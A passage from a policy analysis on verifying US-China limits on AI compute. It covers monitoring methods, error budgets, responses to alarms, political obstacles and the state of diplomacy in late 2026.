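| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common; treaty-grade ones need new designs | Rivals distrust the suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declaration | Needs research; some versions would fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
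| Power and other sensors | Sensors estimate total use, and secure computers rerun samples | Needs research; would fit existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Ready | Staff may lie well |
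| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | In use, without the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

All six layers are meant for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. Even if every layer works well, the system doesn't cover small clusters.

Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 30% chance of exposing a particular violation within a year. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or about 12%. But a government can weaken several layers at once, even though Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". Confining a project to one small military unit, for example, leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, people to interview and messages to intercept. If there is a 20% chance that the state has found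 a way to evade all six layers, the chance that the violation escapes rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.118, or about 29%. A seventh layer would then add little unless it failed for different reasons from the rest.

### Readiness, time and cost

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. They judge that agreements to pool resources for a common goal are verifiable now, and that rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

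Harack and colleagues' plan requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse secret data without revealing it. They designed the plan for difficult conditions, assuming that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Estimates of one to two years for the monitoring in Plan A probably differ from theirs partly because Plan A starts with inference alone.

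The joint US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. Inspectors and auditors fit under oversight, reruns and cryptographic proofs under proof, and secure chips and network devices under infrastructure. Oversight is the closest to ready, but it reveals the most to foreigners. Proofs reveal much less, but the best prototype handles only about a thousand tokens at a time. Infrastructure could cover all the work at a site, but it takes longest to install and requires both sides to trust the equipment.

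Time and mutual suspicion look harder to overcome than the cost of monitoring. If a state had 10 million chips in racks of 100 and paid an assumed $5,000 for the monitoring device on each rack, the devices would cost $500 million. The chips, at about $30,000 each, would cost $300 billion. Research, inspectors and the secure facilities would add to the cost of monitoring.

The parties could introduce the checks in stages, starting with inference, as Plan A does. In a discussion of MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one reply suggests relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. But such an audit comes after the training the parties wanted to prevent.

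Experience with nuclear weapons also favours an early start. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares three types of nuclear agreement with possible rules on AI chips. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that arms control has already overcome. This preparation consists of developing an affordable way to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an initial, incomplete inspection system with legal powers that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. New technology can also widen political options. Harack and colleagues cite new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War, which eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

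The comparison has limits. Harack and colleagues think AI agreements are about as verifiable as older ones when the two are similar, for example when one state transfers sensitive technology to another. They regard rules on computation as a new problem, because someone standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is calculating. Inference is especially hard to verify because the same chips and model can switch quickly between permitted and forbidden work.

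### A combined error budget

A worked example shows how the errors add up. Suppose a state declares 10 million H100-equivalents. All three error rates below are assumptions:

- The state hides another 5%, or 500,000. This may be optimistic, since Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China is about a third of that country's stock.
- Another 2%, or 200,000, sit in clusters too small to register.
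- Operators misclassify 6% of the declared use, or 600,000. This is the error that Dean and Larsen hope strong auditing could achieve.

Together, 1.3 million H100-equivalents escape the agreement's control. The misclassified chips are already part of the declared 10 million, though, so the state's real total is 10.7 million. How much the errors matter depends on the rule:

| Rule | Allowed | Possible excess | Excess as a share of the allowance |
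|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all computing | 10 million | 0.7 million | 7% |
| At most 20% for AI research | 2 million | 1.3 million | 65% |
| At most 10% for AI research | 1 million | 1.3 million | 130% |

The errors would have little effect if they were spread over everything the state does. Even if all 1.3 million were additional, the state would have only 13% more compute, which is 0.05 of a tenfold increase on a log scale (log10 of 1.13). On FrontierMath, where each tenfold increase in tokens added 11.7 points, 13% more tokens would add about 0.6 points. AISI's 14-hour horizon for hacking tasks would lengthen by about an hour.

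If a state gave all 1.3 million H100s to one project, they would produce 62 trillion tokens a day at 2 million tokens per chip-hour. On the earlier assumption that an hour of skilled work takes 5 million tokens, that equals a full day's work by about 1.6 million researchers. Under the 10% rule, the hidden part of the research programme would be larger than the permitted part.

The parties should therefore improve whichever check matters most for their rule. Reducing misclassification from 6% to 1% would cut the possible excess in research from 1.3 million to 800,000, but would not help verify a cap on all computing. Finding half the hidden chips would help with both. Because an error that is small relative to the total can be large relative to one use, the parties would also have to agree in advance on how large a secret project they could tolerate.

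### What happens after an alarm

Most alarms would need investigation before anyone could act on them. In simulation, the site-level power detector caught 87% of the best-disguised runs in a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If a site has a one in 1,000 chance of secretly training on any given day, 100,000 days of readings from such sites would include about 100 real cases. The detector would catch 87 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so slightly less than half of its alarms would be correct.

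A second check could settle many cases. If it caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites, and if its errors were independent of the power detector's, a site that failed both would be in violation about 99% of the time. The second check would still miss one violation in ten, so passing it shouldn't automatically close the case.

A sensible procedure would start with cheap steps and set a deadline for each. Within hours, the secure facility could rerun 3,200 recorded requests from the period of the alarm, using about $120 in chip time. If the results didn't explain the alarm, a standing team from both countries could enter the site within a day, inspect the machines and question the staff. The parties would consider pausing the site only after these steps.

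Pausing at every alarm would be expensive. Keeping 100,000 H100s idle for two days costs about $5.6 million in chip time. With one false alarm every 12 days across the 86 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, the annual cost would be around $170 million, not counting the harm to customers who lost service. Repeated false alarms would also make inspectors slower to react to a real one, and a government might suspect its rival of raising alarms to see inside its laboratories.

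Baker and colleagues point out that if an operator refuses to cooperate, parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define refusal itself as a breach. They also recommend caution with monitoring systems that can switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This protects against abuse, but a suspected state with a veto could block the shutdown of its own chips.

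The investigators may have very little time. The next table shows how long H100s at 40% utilisation would take to complete two sizes of training run, once the operator had loaded the software and data:

| Chips switched to training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 146 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 1 million | 21 minutes | 35 hours |

A team that arrived within a day could stop a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips with two weeks to spare, but it would be far too late to stop one of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit. Slow cables between racks would help, because the operator would have to replace them before it could train by ordinary methods, and inspectors might notice the work. Nothing comparable would delay forbidden inference, because an operator can switch agents from customer service to AI research by changing their instructions.

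### Obstacles to consent

Armies and intelligence agencies are likely to object most strongly to inspection. Exempting 3% of the state's compute for secret work would add 300,000 H100-equivalents to the 1.3 million already outside control. The exempt chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five days. The parties could limit the danger without looking at the work itself by counting the exempt chips, metering the power to their buildings and requiring slow links between racks. Those conditions would hinder large-scale training, but the armed forces could still run as much inference as the chips could handle. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors of a data centre don't also learn about a military base.

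Companies would worry about their trade secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest checking only large-scale computing and having both sides vet and restrict the monitoring devices. Most individual users' own machines would then not be monitored directly, but verifiers could still rerun the requests those users send to a large service.

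The hardest political problem may be that the two countries start from very different positions. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had about 2 million. Halving both stocks would probably not appeal to China, because the American lead would stay at about eight to one. The United States is unlikely to want a common ceiling of 2 million, which would require it to give up about 14 million.

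The same percentage error also represents far more compute in the United States than in China. If 13% of American compute escaped control, that would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, as much as China's whole stock. The same share of China's compute would be about 270,000. Beijing could reasonably demand more accurate checks on American sites than Washington would need on Chinese ones, though Washington would answer that smuggling already makes the Chinese count less reliable.

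Each side's willingness to accept such terms depends on how much it thinks it would gain from a lead in AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, suggests that rivals might want to agree to declare large training runs in advance if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a short lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead brings a permanent advantage, each side has a strong reason to hide its work. The article deals with training, but the same reasoning applies to a hidden programme of AI research agents.

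AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vice President JD Vance voiced this worry. He said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. Better verification could address that objection, but it can't persuade a government that expects to win the race to give up its lead.

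### Where governments stood in early December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety, but not about limiting compute. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the United States issued no matching statement at first, and predicts that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage will complicate the talks.

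Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The quoted passages mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not compute. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

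The incident channel could one day carry alarms about compute, but the governments have not said publicly who would staff it, what they must report or what should follow a report, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides planned to share testing methods.

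Neither government has explained how the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A commander could satisfy the understanding while using unlimited inference to choose targets, as long as a person gave the final order.

Compute comes up between the two governments mostly as a source of conflict. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting. Reuters reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also welcomed new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. China would have little reason to open its data centres to American inspectors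 if it expected the United States to use their findings to tighten export controls.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries through a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. It would not limit compute, although the independent checks could eventually include some of the methods used to verify such a limit.

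At the United Nations, the Scientific Advisory Board's brief does deal with compute, but it is scientific advice and commits no government to negotiate.

On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Governments could fund and test such tools now, long before they agree on a cap.

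Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts from the two governments, and leaving red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. These exchanges could include a joint test of a power meter or a network device on a small, unclassified cluster, which would show each side how well the equipment works without exposing a frontier laboratory. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the issues left to settle.
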